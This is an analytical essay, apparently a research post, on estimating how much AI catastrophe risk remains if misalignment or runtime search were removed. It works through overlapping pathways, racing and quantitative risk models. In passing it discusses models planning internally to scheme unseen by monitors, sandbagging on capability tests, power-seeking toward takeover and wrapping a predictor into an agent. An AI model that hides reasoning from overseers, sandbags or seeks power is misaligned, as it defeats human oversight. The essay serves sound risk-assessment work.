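If misalignment and misuse were independent, humanity's chance of surviving both would be the product of the two survival chances. With a 12% risk from misalignment and an 8% risk from misuse, removing misalignment would raise that chance from 80.96% to 92%, a gain of 11.04 percentage points instead of 12.

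The difference is much larger when the risks are higher. Suppose misalignment has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has an independent 80% chance. The chance of avoiding both is 10% × 20% = 2%. Removing misalignment, the larger danger, raises this by only 18 points, to 20%, and leaves 82% of the original risk. But if someone has already removed misuse, removing misalignment raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10% to 100%, a gain five times as large.

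*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% would give an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% would give only 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The 5-point increase helps more because it more than doubles the chance of surviving both, while the 40-point increase only doubles it.

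When survival chances multiply, the benefit of raising one depends on the proportion by which it rises. Elga and colleagues prove that the best way to spend a budget depends on each risk's current survival chance divided by how much that chance would rise per dollar. The lower this ratio, the more money the risk should get. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the same reasoning to people choosing what to work on. If AI has a 90% chance of ending the world and biological risks have a 10% chance, a person would have to take nine times as many percentage points off the biological risk as off the AI risk to do as much good.

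Elga and colleagues ran online experiments to test whether people understand this. Participants played the director of an organization that works on existential risks. In each problem, they had to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters, with the goal of minimizing the chance that any of them would happen. The analysis covers 2,072 people in the United States who passed a check that they were following the task.

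Participants spread the money too evenly and spent too little on the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They were better at spending more on disasters where money would achieve more. They don't seem to have been adding up the survival chances by mistake. If they had been, their best strategy would have been to spend everything on the project with the largest effect per dollar, and their choices didn't fit that pattern either.

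Changing how the problems were worded didn't help. The first 783 participants saw how much each project would reduce the chance of a disaster, and another 797 saw how much it would raise the chance of avoiding one. The remaining 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, so most of the calculation was already done for them. Their choices were no better, and 59% of the people who tried this version failed the check, compared with about a third for the other two versions.

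Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers compare complete plans, each labeled with its effect on total risk, rather than look at projects one by one. For AI, this would mean asking forecasters for the total risk with misalignment and the total risk if it were removed in a specified way, instead of misalignment's share.

The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the experiments with policymakers. In the problems, every extra dollar did as much good as the last, which is rarely true in practice. Many of the survival chances were also far lower than most forecasters would give for AI. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first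 chance is worth only 10% more than the same increase in the second. If the chance of surviving the first risk is 80% instead, the increase is worth about 24% more.

Multiplication also requires independence. *What are the odds?* (2025) points out that if some of Cappelen and colleagues' four safeguards exist only when others do, there may really be just two. The 6.25% chance of destruction in the earlier example would then be 25%.

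### Early and late catastrophes

Removing one pathway also gives the others more time to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that all 12 catastrophes involving only misalignment would happen by 2040, and that in 3 of those 12 futures people would have misused AI to cause a catastrophe by 2060 if civilization had lasted that long. If the mixed catastrophes needed both pathways, removing misalignment prevents 12 catastrophes by 2060, not 15. The surviving fraction of the risk is 40% instead of 25%. The 3 later catastrophes don't appear in the original breakdown because a misalignment catastrophe happened first in each of those futures.

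Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that an exposure makes occur earlier. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that causes asthma in someone who would have developed it later anyway. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, count such a person as a case the exposure caused, but not as a case that would have been absent at the end of the study without the exposure. A factor can therefore cause more cases than its removal would prevent.

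According to Gatto and Campbell, people are more likely to have a second cause that would produce the same outcome if the first were removed when the two causes share a component. For misalignment and misuse, that component is powerful AI. If a world narrowly avoids takeover by a misaligned system, someone in it could probably still misuse AI to cause a catastrophe.

The surviving fraction also depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Suppose misalignment and misuse each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. By symmetry, misalignment's share is always half:

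| Period | Total risk | Risk without misalignment | Surviving fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.2% | 9.6% | 53% |
| 50 years | 63.4% | 39.5% | 62% |
| 300 years | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95% |

Lee and Wu describe the same pattern in deaths from smoking. Over a long enough period, smokers and nonsmokers all die, so the fraction of deaths attributable to smoking falls to zero, even though smoking shortens many lives. In the AI example, removing misalignment would likewise raise humanity's expected survival time from about 50 years to about 100, but would hardly change the chance of a catastrophe within 300 years.

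## What removing runtime search would change

The subtraction claim's surviving fraction of 40% assumes that the pathways don't overlap. It also assumes that misalignment catastrophes need runtime search, that the other pathways stay the same without it, and that search disappears everywhere. To judge any of these last three assumptions, a forecaster first has to decide what removing search means, because an AI system can search in more than one place.

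### Where search can happen

A system can search inside its neural network or in reasoning it writes out. Software can also search by calling the system repeatedly, and a person can search by asking the system for options and picking one.

| Where the search happens | Example | What a ban would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the network | A model compares several moves internally before it outputs one | Computations that are very hard to read |
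| In written reasoning | A model writes out two plans, finds a flaw in one and follows the other | Comparing options in text |
| In outside software | A program asks a model for eight solutions, tests them and keeps the best | Short programs that anyone with access to the model can write |
| In a person | An official asks for five strategies and their likely results, then chooses | People thinking about the answers they get |

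Developers can often move search from one of these places to another. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) compares two ways of adding search to a language model that plays chess and other board games. In external search, a separate program explores possible continuations, using the model to guide the search and judge positions. In internal search, the model writes out a tree of possible moves as text before choosing one. Both methods made the model play substantially better, so a developer barred from using one could switch to the other.

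Something similar works for programming. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares two versions of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same size and architecture, one that reasons in writing before it answers and one that answers straight away. The reasoning version got one attempt at each coding problem, while the other got eight, and software chose among those eight using the problem's public tests. On one benchmark, the eight quick attempts came within 0.2 percentage points of the single reasoned one and took less than half the time and energy. They were 1.3 points worse on a second benchmark and 1.3 points better on a third.

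A rule against written reasoning would therefore make little difference to a programmer on these problems, as long as the programmer could retry. But coding problems come with tests that score each attempt immediately. Nobody can make eight attempts to seize power and keep the best one, so for plans like that the software would have to predict how each attempt would turn out, and those predictions could be wrong.

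Search inside the network is the hardest kind to find. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning that a model does without writing it down. They count it as planning only if the model internally represents a later word, and that representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant".

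Among the Qwen-3 models tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently chose the right article. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed to choose "an", making those features five times stronger greatly improved its performance. The models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

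Preparing for one word is much simpler than comparing plans by their predicted outcomes, so this isn't evidence of runtime search in the full sense. It does show that a network can work toward a later output without any visible reasoning, and that this ability grows with size. An inspector couldn't rely on behavior to detect it, because one model may plan for a task that another does without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, improvises on a rhyming task that Anthropic's Claude had solved by planning.

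Banning only written reasoning could even make misalignment more dangerous. Overseers can read that reasoning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen warn that hidden planning might let a model scheme without alerting outside monitors. If developers made up for the lost reasoning by training larger networks, more of the planning might happen where overseers can't see it.

A ban would also need a precise definition of runtime search. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to spend more computing power on an answer: continuing a single line of reasoning, producing several complete answers and voting on or checking them, and exploring partly finished solutions. Exploring partial solutions is clearly search, but a single line of reasoning may just be long arithmetic. A navigation app that compares routes by predicted travel time and picks the fastest fits the definition of runtime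 search, but nobody considers it a takeover risk.

The subtraction claim is strongest if the removal covers search in networks, written reasoning and software, at least for AI systems with broad abilities. Even then, people could ask those systems for options and choose among them.

### Could a system without search cause a misalignment catastrophe?

In 2023, some researchers supported the second premise by arguing that an AI system can take over by itself only if it has both general knowledge and agency, which here means steering the world toward a particular state over a long period. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is very good at steering but has knowledge only of Go. A language model that just predicts text has broad knowledge but isn't steering toward anything. On this view, neither would take over by itself, although people could still misuse the language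 model.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* further divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). It argues that dangerous agency requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The Scientist AI proposal restricts both goals and the ability to act, because agency comes in degrees and either restriction alone might not fully work.

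These arguments support removing agency, which is different from removing runtime search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. It also notes that a chess network can propose a move instantly, using planning that is only implicit in what it has learned. Ruoss and colleagues' network does this. Someone could therefore accept that a takeover requires agency and still deny that it requires search.

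An example from debates among alignment researchers shows how a system can go wrong without searching. Suppose developers train a lunar lander in a simulation where every landing pad happens to be red. The lander learns three rules:

- If there is red ground to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If there is red ground to the right, do the reverse.
- If the red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

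If the real landing pads are blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer competently into the crater. The lander has the same kind of flaw as the maze agent that learned to reach red things, but it never compares options or predicts outcomes.

One objection to the example is that a lander in the wrong crater is not a catastrophe, and that a list of rules could never outwit humanity. Defenders of the example reply that the rules could call on much more powerful routines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Finding the fastest route is itself a search, but the defenders answer that the routine would work correctly and the fault would still lie in the rules that decide when to use it.

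They may be right about where the fault lies, but the second premise requires only that the catastrophe couldn't happen without search. If bad rules are dangerous only when they can use a search routine, removing the routine prevents the catastrophe, even though the rules are just as bad. To refute the premise, the example would have to include a system competent enough to cause a catastrophe using learned responses alone.

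Skeptics doubt that such a system could compete with one that plans. They point out that evolution could have given humans only a large set of habits but also gave us the ability to plan, presumably because habits weren't enough in a complicated world. But humans are only one case, and evolution couldn't train a brain on billions of solved problems, as Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network.

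Developers could try the same thing outside chess by training a system on records of plans made by people or by programs that search. The system might then take the step a good planner would take, without doing any planning itself. It would probably perform worst in situations unlike any in its training data, such as a world takeover. But many of the steps toward a takeover are familiar, because people have hacked computers, bribed officials and overthrown governments, and have written about it.

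More generally, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that an AGI guided by many competing heuristics, or rules of thumb triggered by particular situations, would be unable to plan. Some kinds of reinforcement learning train a network to link situations to rewarding actions, but this doesn't determine how the trained network chooses an action, so the network may learn to plan internally. They also expect developers to want AGI that can plan, because planning works in a wider range of situations than fixed habits.

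An AGI that can't plan even internally may still learn heuristics for seeking power, because training favors useful heuristics and power is useful for most goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare this to people. They find it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and think that in some people this could come from learned habits in which power over others serves their personal goals.

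This makes it plausible that an AI system without search would *tend* to seek power, but less plausible that it would succeed. Training might reward a system for obtaining extra computing time or hiding a mistake, but not for defeating a government, because that will never have happened in training. The habit would have to carry over from small cases to a much larger one, against opponents who change their tactics. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems guided by heuristics may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, and that some could be misaligned but pose a comparatively low risk of takeover. Nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments.

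However, a misalignment catastrophe might happen without any single AI capable of plotting it. Ants that follow one another's trails usually find food, but sometimes a trail closes into a circle and the ants march around it until they die, though none of them planned it. If people handed most of the economy and the military to AI systems with slightly wrong habits, those systems could likewise leave humanity in a situation it couldn't recover from, without any of them searching for a way to take control. This is probably the most serious challenge to the second premise, because it doesn't require AI systems that rely on learned habits to outmaneuver people.

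If the premise fails, some misalignment risk remains, so more than 40% of the total risk survives. In the illustrative 10% risk, misalignment accounts for 6 percentage points. If a sixth of the misalignment catastrophes would still happen without search, 1 point would remain along with the 4 from other pathways, and 50% of the total risk would survive.

### What would happen to misuse

The third premise is that those other 4 points would stay the same, but there are reasons to expect them to fall. An attacker with autonomous agents can run many copies at once and leave them to work around obstacles. Without search, a person has to read the results and decide what to do next, and no one can do that for thousands of operations at a time. Removing search would therefore hinder a would-be dictator more than terrorists who needed only a few dangerous answers.

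People can also do the planning themselves. The people behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, spent years making the strategic decisions, so the worm did not have to make any. An AI system that wrote such programs much faster and better than any human would be dangerous in the same people's hands even if it could not plan.

Scientist AI shows how this could happen even with a system that its designers intend to be safe. It would answer questions by estimating how likely different statements are to be true, given the evidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that someone could use these answers to design a bioweapon or to write propaganda tailored to its audience. A user could also turn the system into an agent, deliberately or by accident:

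1. The user gives a goal and asks what an agent pursuing it would do next.

2. Software outside the system carries out the answer.

3. The software adds the results to the next question, and the process repeats.

The Scientist AI only answers questions, but the system as a whole pursues a goal. Runtime search would also be easy to add. The software could query the Scientist AI for ten possible actions and how likely each is to achieve the goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. Predicting outcomes accurately is arguably the hardest part of runtime search, and it is what a Scientist AI would be built to do.

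A newer paper on the proposal is explicit about this limit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that the part of the system that makes predictions, the Predictor, is unlikely to be dangerous in its own right. The training process rewards it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for the effects of its answers on the world. They prove that, under certain assumptions:

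chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained Predictors are grouped by how badly they fit the data, R is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

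Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many wrong safety judgments that all fit together, which random errors would rarely produce. They expect C to be small because training gives no direct signal that favors harmful Predictors. Both expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements. The design is also unfinished, since the paper only lists requirements for the part of training that separates facts about the world from things people have merely said.

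Even if the bound were extremely low, it would apply only to misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. A forecaster who fully accepted their result could remove the corresponding misalignment risk but would learn nothing about the other 4 points.

Their result is also about removing goals, so it is only indirect evidence about removing search. The system could spend extra time on a hard question by generating several possible explanations and averaging their predictions. It would be considering explanations rather than choosing actions, so this isn't runtime search as defined here, but a crude ban on extra computation would still prevent it.

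The designers' main protection against misuse is a guardrail that withholds an answer if a Scientist AI estimates that it is too likely to cause harm. This could stop many outside users, but it would do less against a government or company that owned the system and could switch the guardrail off, or against a thief who had copied the whole system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states that technical solutions alone can't deal with these dangers, and also calls for laws and international treaties.

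Misuse could also rise if people trusted search-free systems too much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention, but don't explore, the possibility that alignment techniques that work but aren't reliable enough could make people feel falsely safe and so less cautious, which could make misuse easier. Similarly, a company that believed the danger came from search might publish the weights of a search-free system that it would otherwise have guarded. Each copy might be less useful to an attacker than a system that searches, but far more attackers would have one.

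If the third premise fails, the surviving fraction can therefore rise or fall. If all 6 points of misalignment risk disappeared and the other 4 points fell to 2, the surviving fraction would be 20%. If they rose to 6, it would be 60%. Whether a rise or a fall is more likely depends mostly on who has access to the systems and how much attackers currently rely on AI for planning.

Some of the 4 points may also come from racing that leads to catastrophe in other ways, such as a preventive war. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expresses hope that countries would find it easier to agree on regulation if they could get many of the benefits of AI safely. If so, removing search might reduce this risk too. But countries that thought AI had become safe might see less need for an agreement.

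### If only some developers give up search

The fourth premise is that search disappears everywhere. Developers have a strong reason to keep it because it improves their systems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that language models can solve harder problems when they use more computing power to answer. On *PetriBench* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about situations that keep changing, more reasoning effort consistently improved performance, though the gains shrank as effort increased and some models benefited much more than others. For a given model, longer answers were generally no more likely to be correct than shorter ones.

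So the loss from giving up search would vary by task, and for some tasks it might be small. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that competition between companies and between countries favors systems that are more agentic and autonomous. A developer that gave up search might lose customers to those that kept it, and a country might fear that giving it up would lead to losing a war.

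Bengio and colleagues discuss the worry that competitors would overtake a non-agentic system. They reply that the whole system can still gather information, use tools and act, because developers can put the agency in ordinary code around the Predictor or leave it to people. The goals would be written down where auditors could check them, rather than hidden in the network. This is a reasonable answer for a proposal that aims to make agency visible, but it doesn't support the subtraction claim, because the system still does runtime search if the code around the Predictor compares plans and chooses the best.

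How much risk would remain depends on how developers gave up search. If they all obeyed a ban, none would fall behind its rivals by complying, so the fourth premise would hold. But compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors could read a model's written reasoning and the code around it, but they can't yet reliably tell whether a network plans internally. From the outside, software that makes eight attempts at one problem can also look much like eight customers asking one question each.

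A voluntary rule would probably attract the most careful developers, whose systems were the least dangerous to begin with. Suppose a careful developer accounts for 1 of the 6 points of misalignment risk, an average one for 2 and a careless one for 3. If only the careful developer gives up search, at most 1 point disappears, and the surviving fraction is at least 90%.

The surviving fraction could even exceed 100%. If the careful developer's customers moved to the careless one and raised its contribution from 3 points to 4.5, the total risk would be 10.5%, slightly more than before. The careless developer's contribution could also fall. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more precautions when they differ more in capability, so a rival with a larger lead might slow down. But a failure of the fourth premise raises the surviving fraction unless giving up search makes the remaining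 developers considerably safer.

Search-free systems could also make the remaining searching systems more dangerous. An agent that plans badly because it can't predict how people will react could ask a search-free system for forecasts. If a careful company made an excellent search-free forecasting system available to everyone, other companies' agents could use it to improve their searches.

Developers would have much less reason to resist giving up runtime search if someone invented a search-free design that was as capable as a searching one. They could adopt it without falling behind, and a ban on search would be easier to agree on because nobody would be giving up much. This is the most hopeful case for the fourth premise, but it makes the second and third harder to believe. A system that matched a planner at everything, including strategy in unfamiliar situations, would have learned responses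 good enough to carry out a takeover if its tendencies were bad. It would also be as useful to an attacker as the system it replaced.

A weaker design would reduce the risk from both misalignment and misuse, but it would also give developers a reason to keep runtime search. The subtraction claim holds only if the system without search is too limited to cause a misalignment catastrophe, leaves attackers exactly as dangerous as before, and is used by everyone, either because it is attractive enough or because its use is well enough enforced.

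## Calculating the fraction of risk that survives

Removing runtime search could lower the risk from misalignment, raise or lower the risk from misuse, and change the chance of a race. To estimate the effect on total risk, a forecaster needs a model in which racing affects the other two pathways and every input can change. The model below is about the smallest that does this. All its figures are illustrative and differ from those in the earlier examples.

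### A model with three pathways

Suppose a race has a 50% chance of happening, and the other two risks depend on whether it does:

| | With a race | Without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misalignment catastrophe | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a misuse catastrophe | 12% | 4% |

The model also needs three assumptions:

- Among futures with a race, misalignment and misuse are independent, and the same is true among futures without one.
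- Either pathway is enough for a catastrophe, so if both are present, removing one of them doesn't help.
- Racing causes the whole difference between the two columns, and it leads to catastrophe only through misalignment or misuse.

A future is safe only if it avoids both kinds of catastrophe. With a race, the chance of that is 80% × 88% = 70.4%, so the risk is 29.6%. Without a race, it is 95% × 96% = 91.2%, so the risk is 8.8%. Since a race is as likely as not, the total risk is halfway between the two:

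50% × 29.6% + 50% × 8.8% = 19.2%

The addition rule gives the same answer:

- Misalignment: 50% × 20% + 50% × 5% = 12.5%
- Misuse: 50% × 12% + 50% × 4% = 8.0%
- Overlap: 50% × (20% × 12%) + 50% × (5% × 4%) = 1.3%
- Total: 12.5% + 8.0% − 1.3% = 19.2%

If the two pathways were independent across all futures, the overlap would be 12.5% × 8.0% = 1.0%. The actual overlap is a little larger because a race raises both risks at once.

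The model can now show what would happen if someone removed one pathway and left the rest alone:

| Removal | Risk that remains | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.8% | 10.4 points |
| Misalignment | 8.0% | 11.2 points |
| Misuse | 12.5% | 6.7 points |

The three falls add up to 28.3 points, or 147% of the total risk. The sum exceeds the total because every catastrophe that removing racing would prevent involves misalignment, misuse or both, so adding the falls counts most of them twice. The falls for misalignment and misuse add up to 17.9 points, 1.3 less than the total. The missing 1.3 points are the mixed catastrophes, which would still happen if only one of the two pathways disappeared.

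### Five results from one breakdown

Someone who applied the subtraction claim to this model would take misalignment's 12.5 points away from 19.2% and conclude that 6.7% remains, or 35% of the original risk. The model gives other answers, depending on what removing runtime search does:

| Effect of removing search | Risk with a race | Risk without a race | Chance of a race | Total risk | Surviving fraction |
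|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment falls to zero | 12.0% | 4.0% | 50% | 8.0% | 42% |
| Misalignment falls by three quarters | 16.4% | 5.2% | 50% | 10.8% | 56% |
| Misalignment falls by three quarters, and misuse rises by half | 22.1% | 7.2% | 50% | 14.6% | 76% |
| Misalignment falls to zero, misuse halves, and a race becomes less likely | 6.0% | 2.0% | 30% | 3.2% | 17% |
| Developers in a race keep search, others drop it, and a race becomes more likely | 29.6% | 4.0% | 80% | 24.5% | 128% |

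In the first row, search disappears everywhere, no misalignment catastrophe can happen without it, and nothing else changes. Only misuse remains, so the total is 50% × 12% + 50% × 4% = 8.0%. The subtraction claim is wrong even here, because it also removes the 1.3 points of mixed catastrophes, which misuse would still cause. Subtraction would have been right if the forecaster had counted all the mixed catastrophes as misuse, since misalignment's share would then have been 11.2 points. Misuse would have to become 2.4 times as likely to cancel the whole gain, rising to 28.8% with a race and 9.6% without one.

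The second row allows for systems that cause a catastrophe by following learned tendencies. A quarter of the misalignment risk remains, which is 5% with a race and 1.25% without one:

- With a race: 1 − 95% × 88% = 16.4%
- Without a race: 1 − 98.75% × 96% = 5.2%

The average is 10.8%. A quarter of 12.5% is about 3.1%, but the total is only 2.8 points higher than in the first row, because some of the remaining misalignment catastrophes coincide with misuse.

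In the third row, misuse also rises by half, perhaps because companies guard search-free systems less carefully. It is now 18% with a race and 6% without one:

- With a race: 1 − 95% × 82% = 22.1%
- Without a race: 1 − 98.75% × 94% = 7.2%

The average is 14.6%. Removing search still helps, but the rise in misuse cancels almost half of the benefit. Misuse would have to become about 2.1 times as likely to cancel all of it, compared with 2.4 times when no misalignment remained.

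In the fourth row, the hopeful case, attackers lose agents that could plan for them, so the risk from misuse falls to 6% with a race and 2% without one. Countries also find it easier to agree on limits, so the chance of a race falls to 30%. The total is 30% × 6% + 70% × 2% = 3.2%. Most of the improvement over the first row comes from the lower misuse risk, since halving that risk alone would reduce the total from 8.0% to 4.0%. The subtraction claim is too pessimistic here, because under it twice as much risk would survive as in this calculation.

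In the last row, developers give up search only when they aren't racing. The risk in futures with a race stays at 29.6%. In futures without one, misalignment disappears and the 4% risk from misuse remains. If a race were still 50% likely, the total would be 16.8%, or 88% of the original risk. But governments that believed AI had become safe might do less to prevent a race. If its probability rose to 80%, the total would be 80% × 29.6% + 20% × 4% = 24.5%, which is more than the original risk. The total would exceed the original risk if the probability of a race rose above about 59%.

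All five rows start from the same breakdown, with 12.5% for misalignment, 8.0% for misuse and 1.3% for the overlap. Even a reader who knew those three figures exactly could not use them to choose between 17% and 128%.

### The least that can remain

The breakdown does support the weaker conclusion that at least 42% of the original risk survives if the risk of a misuse catastrophe doesn't fall. A catastrophe of any kind is at least as likely as a misuse catastrophe, so the total risk would still be at least 8.0%, whatever happens to misalignment. Anyone who claims that less than 42% would survive in this model has to argue that removing search would also reduce misuse.

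"Misuse doesn't fall" refers to the overall probability of a misuse catastrophe, which can fall even if attackers remain just as dangerous. If a race became 30% likely and nothing else about misuse changed, the probability of a misuse catastrophe would drop from 8.0% to 6.4%. It would also fall if some misuse catastrophes needed a misaligned system, since removing misalignment would prevent them. The model's assumption that either pathway can cause a catastrophe on its own excludes this case.

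The floor doesn't require misalignment and misuse to be independent, but calculating the surviving fraction from it requires the original total, which depends on the overlap. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, recommends calculating limits when analysts don't know how two events depend on each other. As in the earlier addition example, the limits are the larger of the two probabilities and their sum. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no narrower limits are possible without information about the dependence.

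For 12.5% and 8.0%, the limits are 12.5% and 20.5%. If misalignment disappears and misuse stays the same, the results are:

| How the pathways relate | Original total | Surviving fraction | What subtraction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 20.5% | 39% | 39% |
| They are independent once we know whether there is a race | 19.2% | 42% | 35% |
| Every misuse catastrophe also involves misalignment | 12.5% | 64% | 0% |

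As the pathways overlap more, the fraction of risk that survives removing misalignment grows, but the fraction calculated by subtraction shrinks. With complete overlap, almost two-thirds of the catastrophes would still happen without misalignment, because misuse alone was enough to cause them. Subtraction gives zero, because misalignment is present in every catastrophe.

If a forecaster is confident that misalignment and misuse tend to occur together, the original total is at most 19.5%, its value under independence. At least 41% of the risk would then survive.

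This floor is more useful when the original misuse risk is larger. If misuse had a probability of 1% instead of 8%, the floor would be only 7% or 8% of the original risk, and someone who thinks misalignment is nearly the whole problem could accept that floor without changing their mind. There is also no matching ceiling, because risk rises in one of the five cases and the original breakdown doesn't limit by how much.

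### How current risk models treat dependence

Several groups published quantitative models of AI risk in 2025 and 2026, and some of these represent dependence much as the model above does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The method divides a risk such as cyberattacks into scenarios. For each scenario, experts estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They make these estimates first for attackers without AI help, then for attackers using increasingly capable AI systems.

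The method combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability that depends on its causes. If several events share a cause, such as an attacker's skill, that cause appears separately in the network with an arrow to each event. In the three-pathway model, the race is a shared cause, with arrows to misalignment and misuse. Murray and colleagues combine alternative routes to an attack the same way that model combines pathways, by multiplying the chances that each route fails and subtracting the result from one.

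That calculation assumes that the routes are independent. The method directly handles steps that two routes share, but it leaves out some other connections. For example, attacks that are more likely to succeed would probably attract more attackers, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this. They also decided against using copulas, mathematical functions that can link the probabilities of events when nobody can identify the common cause.

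They do preserve one kind of dependence that surveys can easily lose. An expert who is pessimistic about one step of an attack may be pessimistic about the others too, so each run of their simulation takes all its estimates from a single expert. Someone calculating the surviving fraction could do the same by working out each forecaster's answer separately before combining the results.

The method can't yet show how much of the total risk would remain if one pathway were removed. Murray and colleagues write that decision-makers would ideally have a "total risk" number, but that describing each scenario in enough detail meant giving up some breadth. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, though they expect it to work for biological weapons and loss of control. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes Bayesian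 networks, and its worked example is phishing.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses copulas along with Markov chains, in which the chance of each failure depends on the system's current state. Its example follows a delivery business through demand forecasting, warehouse picking and final delivery, and compares the risks with and without AI. This is the right kind of comparison for judging the effect of removing a source of risk, but late parcels are far less severe than AI catastrophes and, unlike AI catastrophes, companies have records of them.

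Other models cover a single pathway or don't specify how pathways affect each other. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on several factors and multiplies the scores to estimate how close a system is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. In simulations, these scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the risk of losing control. The framework doesn't cover how a change in that risk would affect misuse.

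Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying factors without a reason specific to the pathway, because a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. For example, a system with no autonomy would score zero even though it could still help an attacker. They score misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition separately and combine the four scores with a function, Φ. They point out that the pathways can overlap and affect one another, but they leave Φ unspecified. Specifying it would require scores that are comparable across pathways and an explicit account of how the pathways overlap and depend on one another. Leaving Φ unspecified is more candid than using a simple sum, but their framework can't calculate the fraction of risk that survives either.

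*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington) presents an interactive tree of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, built during the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Users enter their own probability for each pathway and can see how sensitive their overall estimate is to each assumption. To estimate the risk that would remain if one source, such as misalignment, were removed, they would have to change every probability that the removal affects. Lowering only the probability of misalignment would repeat the mistake in the subtraction claim.

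Better models will be hard to build because the number of possible connections between inputs grows quickly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that five inputs can form 10 pairs and ten inputs can form 45. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified, according to the paper. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But adding every connection can make a model worse, since someone has to estimate the strength of each one and there may be no data. Most forecasters would already struggle to estimate the five inputs in the three-pathway model.

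Bayesian networks also can't directly represent feedback, because their arrows aren't allowed to form a loop. For example, racing might cause an accident with a misaligned system, and the accident might frighten governments into ending the race. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* uses equations to model a different loop over time, in which people increasingly depend on AI systems to help them monitor other AI systems. This works as long as people can catch and correct the systems that don't cooperate. If they fall behind, they lose the help they needed to catch up, and the loss of control becomes stable. A small change early on could therefore have a large effect later, which a model with fixed probabilities would miss.

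Misalignment could also distort the estimates themselves. Murray and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Since many risk models rely on such tests, sandbagging would make all of them underestimate the risk at once. If a misaligned system hid how much it could help an attacker, for example, a forecaster might think misuse was unlikely.

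### Reporting a surviving fraction

Even without a complete model, forecasters can report the surviving fraction more clearly, starting by stating what is removed and who removes it. "AI without runtime search" could mean that all developers stop using it in networks, written reasoning and software, or that a few careful companies stop using it in their products. In the three-pathway model, the surviving fraction can be 42% under one meaning and 128% under the other. Forecasters should also give the date of the change and the period over which they count catastrophes.

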